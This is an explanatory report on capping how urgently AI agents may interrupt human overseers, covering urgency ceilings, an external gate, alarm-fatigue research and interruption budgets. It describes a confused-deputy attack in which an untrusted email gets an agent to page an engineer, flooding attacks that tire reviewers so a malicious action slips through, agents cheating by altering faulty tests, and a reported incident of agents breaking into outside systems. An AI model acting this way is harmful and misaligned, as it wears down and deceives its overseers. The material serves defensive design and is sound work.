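# Limiting how urgently an AI system may claim a human's attention

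## How AI agents come to interrupt people, and who can make them do it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, sort email and monitor computer systems. During this work, agents contact people to ask for permission, report problems and raise alarms. Every message takes somebody's attention, and much of what agents pass on comes from emails, web pages and other texts that nobody has vetted. Whoever designs how agents contact people therefore has to stop an unvetted text from setting off a top-priority interruption, while still letting warnings of real emergencies through.

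In a hypothetical case, a company has an agent read its support mailbox. At three in the morning, someone emails from an unknown address to say that an intruder is wiping the payment database and that every minute counts. The agent uses its paging tool to alert the engineer on duty, who gets out of bed, spends forty minutes checking the database and finds nothing wrong.

The company had given the agent the right to page. The email's sender had no such right, but used the agent's without breaking into anything, by writing two sentences. This has long been known in computer security as the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of a requester who has less. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that the problem returns whenever an agent acts on content from an untrusted source, because the agent interprets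 a stranger's email with the same machinery that it applies to its owner's instructions. Conventional software keeps instructions apart from data, but nothing in an agent's structure separates the two. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the same failure between two agents, where one that lacks a permission asks another that has it to act. They consider language models especially prone to this, because training does not generally teach a model to question the authority of whoever sends it a prompt.

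The email is also harder to catch than prompt injection, the best-known attack of this family, in which an attacker plants instructions in a text for the agent to follow. The email contains only a claim, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would find nothing to remove, and the claim might even be true.

AI agents already alert people to urgent messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single steps in which an agent uses a piece of software) made by the company's customers. One of the groups of calls with the highest autonomy was "Monitor email and alert operators to urgent business messages". Anthropic's model rated this group 7.5 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, though the company could not tell whether the calls came from live systems or simulations. The low risk score is reasonable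 for a single message, since one needless alert breaks nothing, but it doesn't account for how a long run of needless alerts affects the person who receives them.

Companies can also easily give an AI agent permission to page people. PagerDuty, which companies use to alert on-call staff, offers a connector for AI assistants, and its *Introduction to MCP Tools* lists creating incidents among the connector's functions. The connector is read-only until the customer enables its write tools. That is a sensible default, but once an agent is allowed to open incidents, the setting doesn't restrict whose instructions it can follow when opening one.

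### Sources, ceilings and the gate

The *overseer* is the person who answers an agent's requests and reports and can stop the agent. In the case above, this is the duty engineer. A *source* is whoever or whatever a message's content came from, such as a staff member, a monitoring program, an agent, an email or a web page. The source may not be the sender. Here the agent paged the engineer, but the content of the message came from a stranger. A system that checks only the sender will treat the stranger's claim as the agent's own.

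*Source trust* is how far people believe a source is honest, competent and hard for an attacker to control. A source can have one of these qualities without the others. An honest colleague may misread a graph, and an intruder who controls a server can make even an excellent monitoring program on it send false reports.

An *urgency level* is one of four ways to deliver a message. The system only stores a Record message. The overseer reads a Digest message in a daily summary and a Queue message some time within the shift. A Page message interrupts the overseer at once. A source's *ceiling* is the highest urgency level that it may obtain by its own claim alone. An independent check that supports the claim can raise the message above that ceiling.

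The agent is a poor choice to apply the ceiling, because the stranger's email has already persuaded it. That job goes to the *gate*, a program outside the agent's control that assigns the final urgency level and delivers the message. Foster argues more generally that because nobody can check in advance everything an agent might decide to do, designers should put the important rules into a small trusted mechanism around it and check that mechanism instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, a "legal interlock" that issues escalations itself, so that the agent cannot generate, suppress or route around one. Under this proposal, the agent's mandate also sets how often escalations may occur, and a flood of them leads to a narrower scope for the agent or to a second human approver. The paper concedes that the design does not control how well a person then judges an escalation.

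A softer approach is to change how the agent itself behaves. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering leader who coached agents to treat human attention as scarce, batch their questions and limit how much each person sees at once. Some staff give one agent the sole job of deciding what to raise with people. This probably prevents many routine, unnecessary interruptions. It cannot replace a gate, because an agent that chooses what to raise has to read the same emails, and a persuasive stranger can mislead it too.

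### Severity, urgency and confidence

People who mark a message "critical" combine three separate judgements into one. *Severity* is how bad the event is, *urgency* is how soon someone must act, and *confidence* is how likely the report is to be true. A security certificate that expires in three weeks and would take the whole shop offline is a severe problem, but it can wait until Monday. A broken login is minor, but someone must fix it immediately if a customer demonstration starts in ten minutes. The email about the database describes something both severe and urgent, with almost no evidence to support it.

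The severity of a harm is not enough to decide who should be woken. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale that Anthropic used to grade the harm in sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. But an engineer woken at three in the morning can do more about a deletion still in progress than about a leak that finished the day before.

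A simple comparison brings the judgements together. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *D* the extra harm if the overseer learns of it later in the shift instead of now, and *c* the cost of interrupting. A Page is worth sending when

*p* × *D* > *c*.

*D* accounts for both severity and urgency, so even a catastrophe has a *D* of zero if nobody can influence it before the overseer would have read about it anyway. In the opening case, the stranger supplied the value of *D*. A source that can claim any amount of harm can push *pD* above *c*, however small *p* is, unless something other than the claim limits the result.

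### Approval requests, reports and alarms

Messages reach overseers through three channels. The first is the **approval request**, which an agent sends before it acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a common pattern in current products, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for instance, offers a plain confirmation and a "return of control", which lets the person change the action's details or add context first.

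*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule for when an agent should ask. It escalates if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what it may spend alone:

*p*<sub>success</sub> < *τ* or action ∈ *A*<sub>irreversible</sub> or cost > *B*.

These conditions all concern the task and not the overseer, so the rule gives the same result for the first request of a shift as for the two-hundredth.

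Software companies have begun to take most of these requests away from people. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a new default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans, under which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Cursor, a code editor with a similar feature, reports that about 7% of chats under automated review are interrupted at least once. These classifiers act partly as a gate, since they help decide whether a person hears about an action at all. But they sort actions by danger, and paging one's own engineer looks harmless, so such a classifier would probably have allowed the page in the opening case.

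A **report** is a message that an agent chooses to send. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models programming problems with faulty tests, which tempt an agent to cheat by altering the tests or writing in the expected answers. Some of the agents also had a tool for reporting the fault to a human team. The tool had fields for the type of issue, an assessment, the approaches already tried and a recommendation, but none for urgency. Every valid report got the same reply, that it was now "queued for human review", so in effect every agent had a ceiling of Queue.

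The channel was still useful. Agents cheated in 23.6% of runs without the tool, in 15.0% with it, and in 5.3% when they also had a written policy against cheating. Reports identified the fault correctly 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning and code comments. So agents will report real problems even when they have no way to claim urgency. However, the experiment covered only nine faulty problems, and in all of them delay did no harm and no outsider tried to influence the report.

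An **alarm** comes from a program that watches agents. Gomez points out that the agent being watched does not start this process, so an alarm can expose an agent that would never have reported itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when an automated security alert started the investigation that uncovered the company's agents breaking into outside systems. Another team had seen signs in May, but the leaders of an earlier response had not known their significance. A gate can hold back a message or lower its level, but it cannot deliver a message that no one sent, so alarms have to reach the gate by a route that the agents do not control.

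Outsiders can exploit each channel differently. They can lead an agent to attempt something that needs approval, feed it a false claim to report, or provoke behaviour that trips an alarm.

### Needless interruptions and missed emergencies

A gate causes a *needless interruption* when it sends a Page about something that could have waited, and a *missed emergency* when it holds something that could not wait at a lower level. Paging on weaker evidence causes more needless interruptions but does not always reduce missed emergencies, because overseers give the hundredth Page less attention than the first.

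Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, the share who stopped a planted dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each escalation wears down the reviewer who must handle the next one, so a policy that escalates more can be less safe. In the paper's demonstration, safety was highest at an escalation rate below 100%.

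Besides tiring people, needless interruptions can lead them to switch the channel off and so miss emergencies. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Even if the engineer never tires, a true alarm about something else has to wait during the forty minutes they spend on a healthy database. The term *c* in the comparison above therefore includes some of the harm from emergencies that the overseer will later handle badly or not see.

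Most of these figures describe programmers clicking through prompts during other work, and they come from a company that was arguing for replacing those prompts. A duty engineer who gets two pages a night is in a different position, so the percentages should not be applied to paging, although the effect very likely runs in the same direction there.

### An invented firm with 40 agents

The example from here on is an invented firm that runs 40 agents, which write code, maintain servers and answer customers' email. One duty engineer per eight-hour shift oversees them. Forty agents is a modest number by current standards. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, after dozens of agents had written the first version. That was a research project at an AI developer,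 but an ordinary firm could easily run 40. If each agent paged the engineer once per shift, the engineer would get a page every twelve minutes on average.

The firm sets these ceilings:

| Source | Ceiling | When the engineer sees the message |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Page | At once |
| Independent monitors | Page | At once |
| The firm's own agents | Queue | Within the shift |
| Outside content, such as emails and web pages | Digest | In the daily summary |

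Under these rules, the email about the payment database goes into the daily summary and does not wake the engineer, because the claim came from outside, even though an agent passed it on. But an agent that discovers a real emergency in the systems it maintains also cannot wake anyone just by reporting it, and if the stranger was telling the truth, a summary the next day comes far too late. The firm then depends on one of its monitors detecting the deletion, or on a quick check of the email's claim that can raise the message above its ceiling.

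## Finding how many interruptions a person can judge well

Ceilings determine who may page the duty engineer, but they don't limit the total number of pages. Staff and monitors at the invented firm could send fifty in one shift without breaking a rule. To choose a limit, the firm has to know how the engineer's judgement changes as interruptions add up. There is little direct evidence about people who oversee AI agents, but a good deal about nurses, whom bedside monitors have interrupted for decades. Hospitals use the term *alarm fatigue* for slower, weaker or missing responses to alarms after many false or unimportant ones.

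### Alarms in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) counts every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible. That is 187 a day at each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

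Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms with the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% for one kind of very slow heartbeat. Even true alarms seldom required action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, the monitors correctly detected 168 runs of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Counting false alarms, roughly one tachycardia alarm in 300 was for an episode that a nurse had to treat.

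Much of the noise came from very few patients. One patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most of the sensors, produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked. Another patient's monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted its settings for a heart condition the staff already knew about. The invented firm should look for such cases before it concludes that its engineer gets too many pages. If one badly configured monitor sends half of them, fixing it is easier than setting a budget for interruptions.

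These counts show how many alarms nurses hear, but not how the alarms affect them. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 210 hours of care by 36 nurses in patients' rooms at a children's hospital. They classed an alarm as needless if it didn't lead to treatment or a consultation and shouldn't have. By that definition, 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were needless. They then timed how long a nurse took to reach the room, or at least look in, when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was inside.

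| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long. On the ward it hardly changed, but the slowest tenth of responses took over an hour, up from over 25 minutes. A firm that tracks only its engineers' average response time could miss this kind of slowdown, because the harm comes from the few pages that go unanswered longest.

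These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The bottom row for intensive care rests on 27 alarms, and the sample was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were, even though a very sick child sets off more alarms and also keeps the nurse busy. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* covered 35 years of research and found only one other study that related alarm load to nurses' response times. In that study, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to those with the fewest, and the number of false alarms made no difference. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers still have no good estimate of how strongly alarm load drives alarm fatigue, and no agreed way to measure the fatigue.

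In a second study by Bonafide's team, reported in HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, response times rose by 15% with every hour of a nurse's shift. If that increase compounds, a response takes more than twice as long in the eighth hour as in the first. The team also suspected that years of needless alarms might matter more than those of the last two hours. A limit per shift would do little against that kind of fatigue, so the firm would have to keep the number of needless pages low all year.

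But nurses do not slow down equally for all alarms. When an alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm, they came within 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found the same pattern in three Swedish emergency departments, two of which had 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow the response to severe alarms by one second, but fewer than five to slow the response to less severe ones by the same amount.

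That is encouraging for a system with a separate Page level, because a distinct top level seems to stay effective even when the levels below it are noisy. But the Swedish researchers timed how quickly someone pressed a button to confirm an alarm. The most severe alarms kept sounding until somebody confirmed them at the bedside, whereas lesser ones could stop by themselves. A person can press the button without thinking much about whether the alarm is true, just as an engineer can acknowledge a page in seconds and still misjudge it.

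### When people stop believing alarms

A nurse who responds slowly to a noisy monitor may be worn out, or may have learned that this monitor is usually wrong. Researchers call this learned distrust the *cry-wolf effect*. The difference matters for the budget because rest and fewer interruptions help a tired overseer, while one who distrusts a source needs that source to be right more often.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports the classic experiment. Alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding computer task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. For example, they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered nearly all or nearly none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*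 (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the experiment, found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

Matching feels like a fair compromise, but it is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike. Take *p*, *D* and *c* from the earlier comparison: the probability that a report is true, the extra harm from learning of it late, and the cost of interrupting. Suppose an engineer answers a random fraction *q* of the pages from one source. The expected loss per page is

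(1 − *q*) × *p* × *D* + *q* × *c*.

The first part is the harm from true pages left unanswered, and the second is the burden of answering pages. The loss changes linearly with *q*, so it is lowest when the engineer answers either every page or none. With *p* = 0.25 and *D* = 20*c*, the average loss is *c* for answering every page, 5*c* for ignoring every page, and 4*c* for matching. An engineer who matches would also miss three out of four real emergencies from that source. A duty engineer with a job to lose probably won't ignore pages outright, the way students in a laboratory do, and is more likely to glance at the page and go back to bed.

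Evidence from outside the laboratory is divided. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004 with the share of local warnings that had been false alarms. Where this share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. They estimated that false alarms led to about as many casualties as longer warning times prevented, so forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

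*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reached a different result by asking people directly. It reports that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but in its four surveys of 4,162 residents of the Southeast, the actual share in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual local rate. A false-alarm rate that people do not know seems unlikely to shape their behaviour. But deaths are a firmer measure than what people tell a survey about sheltering, and neither study could assign false alarms to places at random.

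Air traffic control offers the best case against the cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond to them, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. Many controllers had acted before the alert came.

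Controllers are already watching the traffic when an alert sounds, so they can judge it against what they see. A nurse in the corridor and a resident in bed have only the alarm to go on, as does the duty engineer at three in the morning. The firm can give the engineer something to judge the alert against by including evidence in the page, such as the graph that rose or the log entries that record the deletions. The controllers also had far better alarms than the nurses, since about half of theirs were true. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an alerting system may outperform a person alone only if the system's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

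Keeping pages believable is difficult when emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 events in a shift, one of which is a real emergency. Even if it almost always catches that one and wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand, it will send about ten false pages for each true one. The firm therefore cannot rely on accurate monitors alone. It has to track both the number of pages and the share that prove true.

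### How often people stop a dangerous command

The closest evidence on people who oversee agents comes from the 1,053 testers whom a research vendor hired for Anthropic's August 2026 study of permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

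The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, or about one in twenty. From these figures, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Having a person review everything the check allows would therefore add very little, at least if they review it as these testers did.

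The check's catch rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people and may not be the alarm fatigue it resembles. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing depended on elapsed time, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have been overrepresented among those who had seen at least 50. The 17% may matter more to a designer, because it means that testers who had seen few prompts still approved five out of six dangerous commands. A shorter list of the same prompts would not have made them good reviewers.

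Anthropic sells the product that it tested. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a database. People may read more carefully when their own work is at stake, although the testers may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills the gap. It reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check did better in the later test, where the commands were plainly dangerous.

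Evidence from ordinary use supports the test's result, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which make up much of what the invented firm's duty engineer oversees.

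People look harder at some requests than at others. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts for single actions, but 39% of the plans that the agent submits before it starts work. This shows that the same people who approve nearly all commands will stop and disagree when a request concerns something they understand and care about. It does not prove that they find more errors in plans, because a user may reject a safe plan that describes the wrong feature. Plans also come up less often, and one decision about a plan can replace dozens about the commands that carry it out.

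The wording of a request matters as well. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or of flaws that would let them. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31, the user could not tell from the prompt what approval would do. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Even a well-rested reviewer would have failed in some of these cases, though the reports cannot show how often review works, because people don't report its successes.

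Habit may also weaken the skills that review requires. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on automation research to argue that people who mostly approve a machine's work gradually lose the practice they need to catch its mistakes. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important decisions. Their position paper includes no trial of these measures on people who supervise agents, but rotation at least is easy to try.

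### A model of a tiring reviewer

The argument that more escalation can make a system less safe rests on a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan. The model starts with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 of them safe and 83 as needing approval or a block. A language model gives each action a risk score, and a guard sends every action above some threshold to a human reviewer and allows the rest. The probability that the reviewer judges a request correctly is

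*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *load* − *C*)),

where *load* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Up to *C* requests, the reviewer makes no mistakes. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. With *C* = 25, reliability is 1 at the 25th request, 0.5 at the 50th and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

The guard can thus fail in two ways. With a high threshold it allows dangerous actions without asking anyone, and with a low one it exhausts the reviewer. Turan tried every threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through:

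| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With *C* = 25, the formula gives a reviewer who sees all 125 actions an average reliability of about 0.48, and one who sees only 80 of them (64%) an average of about 0.65. The guard lets some danger through among the other 45 actions, but the reviewer catches enough extra danger among the 80 to more than offset this.

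Turan also simulated *flooding*, in which an attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones so that the reviewer gets too many requests to judge properly. A cautious guard that sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer will pass on 44 of the attacker's first 50. The malicious action is then the 45th request, and by that point the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 0.6, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% of harmless actions passes on 13 of those 50, which leaves the reviewer fresh. The attacker then needs about 100 harmless actions to get past the reviewer, but with about 250, the attack succeeds 80% of the time even against this guard.

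Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and says that the result follows from it. The curve ignores the time between requests, so a reviewer who takes a day off after the 65th request comes back just as tired. The firm therefore cannot use the model to find how many requests per hour are safe. The curve also starts at too high a detection rate, because Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is below the curve's lowest value. The testers' results match the curve only in that reviewers catch less as requests accumulate. A designer can conclude from the model that the best number of requests is probably below the maximum, but has to measure real overseers to find it.

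Measuring how well a person judges interruptions requires cases with clear answers, and many cases in Turan's data have none. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled the same 125 actions, and their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers were language models in assigned roles, so human engineers might agree more or less. A firm should not mark its engineer wrong on a case where competent colleagues would disagree.

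### Setting the duty engineer's interruption budget

An *interruption budget* is the number of interruptions allowed in a period, for one source or for all sources together. The firm has to set the total first, since each source's share must fit within it. The firm should treat pages and approval requests separately, because a page takes the engineer away from other work or sleep, whereas most approval requests can wait in the Queue.

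For pages, the firm begins by keeping records for a month. It notes when each page arrived, when the engineer responded, how long the engineer was busy with it and whether it was both real and urgent. It looks at the slowest responses as well as the typical one, and repairs any monitor that sends far more than its share. The records cannot show whether the engineer would have recognised a dangerous case among the routine ones. For that, the firm adds one harmless test page per shift, at a random point, and picks only cases on which its senior engineers agree. With three shifts a day, this gives 90 tests in 30 days. Suppose they come out like this:

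| Pages already handled in the shift | Test pages | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| 3–5 | 30 | 25 (83%) |
| 6 or more | 20 | 12 (60%) |

If the firm wants its engineers to judge at least 80% of pages correctly, the first limit, *J*, is six pages per shift, based on these invented results.

The second limit comes from time, because a new page has to wait while the engineer deals with an earlier one. Let *h* be the average time that a page takes, *T* the length of the shift and *u* the largest share of the shift that the firm will let pages fill. If a page takes 25 minutes on average, six pages fill 150 of the 480 minutes, and an emergency that arrives at a random moment has a 31% chance of finding the engineer busy. The firm may decide that this chance should not exceed one in four, so that *u* = 0.25. The budget *B* is the lower of the two limits, with the second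 rounded down:

*B* = min(*J*, *u* × *T* / *h*) = min(6, 0.25 × 480 / 25) = min(6, 4.8), which gives 4.

Four pages a shift for 40 agents allows only one page about each agent's work every ten shifts. In this example, the engineer could handle more pages if each took less time, for instance because it included the evidence that the engineer would otherwise have to look up. At 15 minutes per page, the time limit rises to eight pages, and the limit set by the engineer's judgement becomes the lower of the two.

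The firm's first month of data is too little to settle how many pages an engineer can judge well. With 25 correct answers out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%, so engineers might already fall below the standard at the fourth page. The tests would need to run for several months to settle this. Until then, it is safer to stay at four pages or fewer and to compare the result with the alarm limits that industrial control rooms use.

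A limit of four pages for the whole shift also allows all four in the first hour. Given what Bonafide's team found over two-hour periods, the firm could add a limit of two pages in any two hours. It could also hand the pager to a colleague before the last hours of a long shift, in line with Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation. The budget should hold back doubtful claims without blocking verified emergencies. If one arrives after the fourth page, the gate still sends it, and the firm calls in a second engineer.

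Approval requests need different treatment because there are so many more of them. If each of the 40 agents asks for permission 20 times in a shift, the engineer gets 800 requests, or one every 36 seconds. Cutting these to 50 would not be enough, because Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands even at the start. The firm would do better to let an automated check handle single commands and have the engineer approve one plan per agent. At five minutes each, 40 plans take 200 minutes. Together with four pages, that fills 300 of the shift's 480 minutes, and the engineer can put a plan aside when a page comes in.

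Plans need their own tests, since a 39% rejection rate among Claude Code's users doesn't establish that people spot the dangerous ones. The firm can occasionally plant a flawed plan and compare how often engineers catch it when it's the fifth plan of the shift and when it's the thirty-fifth. It should also recalculate both budgets whenever it adds agents, replaces a monitor or changes what a page contains, because any of these can affect how long an interruption takes and how well the engineer judges it.

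## Defining urgency levels and keeping the top one rare

Four pages a shift are enough only if the firm saves them for messages that cannot wait. Labels such as "critical" and "high priority" leave that judgement to whoever writes the message, and most people think their own problem is urgent. The firm needs to define each level by facts, so that two people who disagree about a message's level can check the facts to settle it.

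### Two questions and a named action

Two questions are enough to set the urgency level of nearly any message: what happens if nobody acts, and how long is there to act before it happens? Engineers in other fields ask the same two questions. EEMUA's *Alarm Priority*, a definition from an association of companies that run industrial plants, ranks alarms "by severity and response time". Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, which explains the reasoning behind the medical alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8, bases priority on how severe the harm would be and how quickly it would occur if nobody corrected the problem.

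A page should also name something that only a person can do, and has to do now. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) glossary defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires action from the operator. The firm shouldn't apply this too strictly, because nobody may know the remedy for a new kind of emergency yet. It should count "Find out why no customer has been able to pay since 02:40" as an action, but not "please be aware of unusual activity". Medical practice is more lenient. According to *When is an Alarm not an Alarm* (O'Brien, 2018), a draft amendment to the medical standard also admits alarms that require only the clinician's awareness.

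The invented firm writes its levels down like this:

| Level | If nobody acts | Time left to act | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Customers cannot pay, data is lost for good, or the firm loses over $10,000 | Less than the engineer needs to reach the queue | One named action, at once |
| Queue | The same harm later, or smaller harm, or an agent stands idle | Under two days | Decide or repair within the shift |
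| Digest | Harm or extra work | Two days or more | Plan the work |
| Record | Nothing | No limit | Nothing |

The boundary for the Digest is two days because a message can wait almost a day before anyone reads the summary, and the reader then needs time to act. The first row replaces the word "serious" with three conditions that anyone at the firm can check. Other firms would choose different conditions.

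Six messages show how the levels work:

| Message | If nobody acts | Time left | Action only a person can take | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor reports that an unknown account is deleting rows from the payment database | Data lost for good | Minutes | Cut off the account | Page |
| An agent reports that source code leaked yesterday and that the leak is closed | Customers hear of it from others | A day | Decide whom to tell | Queue |
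| An agent asks for approval of a plan | The agent stands idle | The shift | Approve or reject | Queue |
| A monitor reports that a security certificate expires in three weeks | The shop goes offline | Three weeks | Approve the renewal | Digest |
| A login fails ten minutes before a customer demonstration | The demonstration fails | Ten minutes | None, since an agent may reset it | Record |
| A stranger's email claims that an intruder is wiping the payment database | Data lost for good, if true | Minutes, if true | Cut off the account, if true | Digest |

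The leak can wait, however severe it is, because it is already over. The login problem has a short deadline, but no message goes to a human because an agent can fix it. If the reset fails, the message goes to the Queue and the firm may lose the demonstration, a risk it accepted when it defined the Page level. The certificate starts in the Digest, but the gate should store its expiry date and reassess the level as that date approaches, so that an ignored renewal moves to the Queue two days before the shop would go offline.

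The stranger's email would be a Page if it were true, but the ceiling for outside content keeps it in the Digest.

### Alarm priorities in refineries and hospitals

Plant operators have two main guides to alarms, the standard ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and EEMUA's publication 191. Both concern how many alarms a person gets as well as how to rank them. Emerson, which makes control systems, lists typical targets along with the limits beyond which a plant should act:

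| Measure | Target | Act if |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share with medium priority | About 15% | Over 25% |
| Share with low priority | About 80% | Under 50% |

At 12 alarms an hour, an operator gets 96 in an eight-hour shift, and 5% of these is 4.8. The target for high-priority alarms is therefore close to the four pages that the invented firm allows. At the limits for action, the same calculation gives about 22. The firm's figure is at the low end of this range, but that offers only some reassurance, because the figure came from made-up test results and a control-room operator is awake at a console with the whole plant on display.

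The gate should calculate the 5% as a share of the alarms that actually reach the operator, as Emerson's table does, rather than of the alarms that engineers have configured. *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, from the safety consultancy exida, reports that trainees often ask which of these the split applies to. A plant may give high priority to only five of its 100 alarms, but if one of those five has a loose sensor and sounds 50 times in a shift, most of what the operator hears may be high priority.

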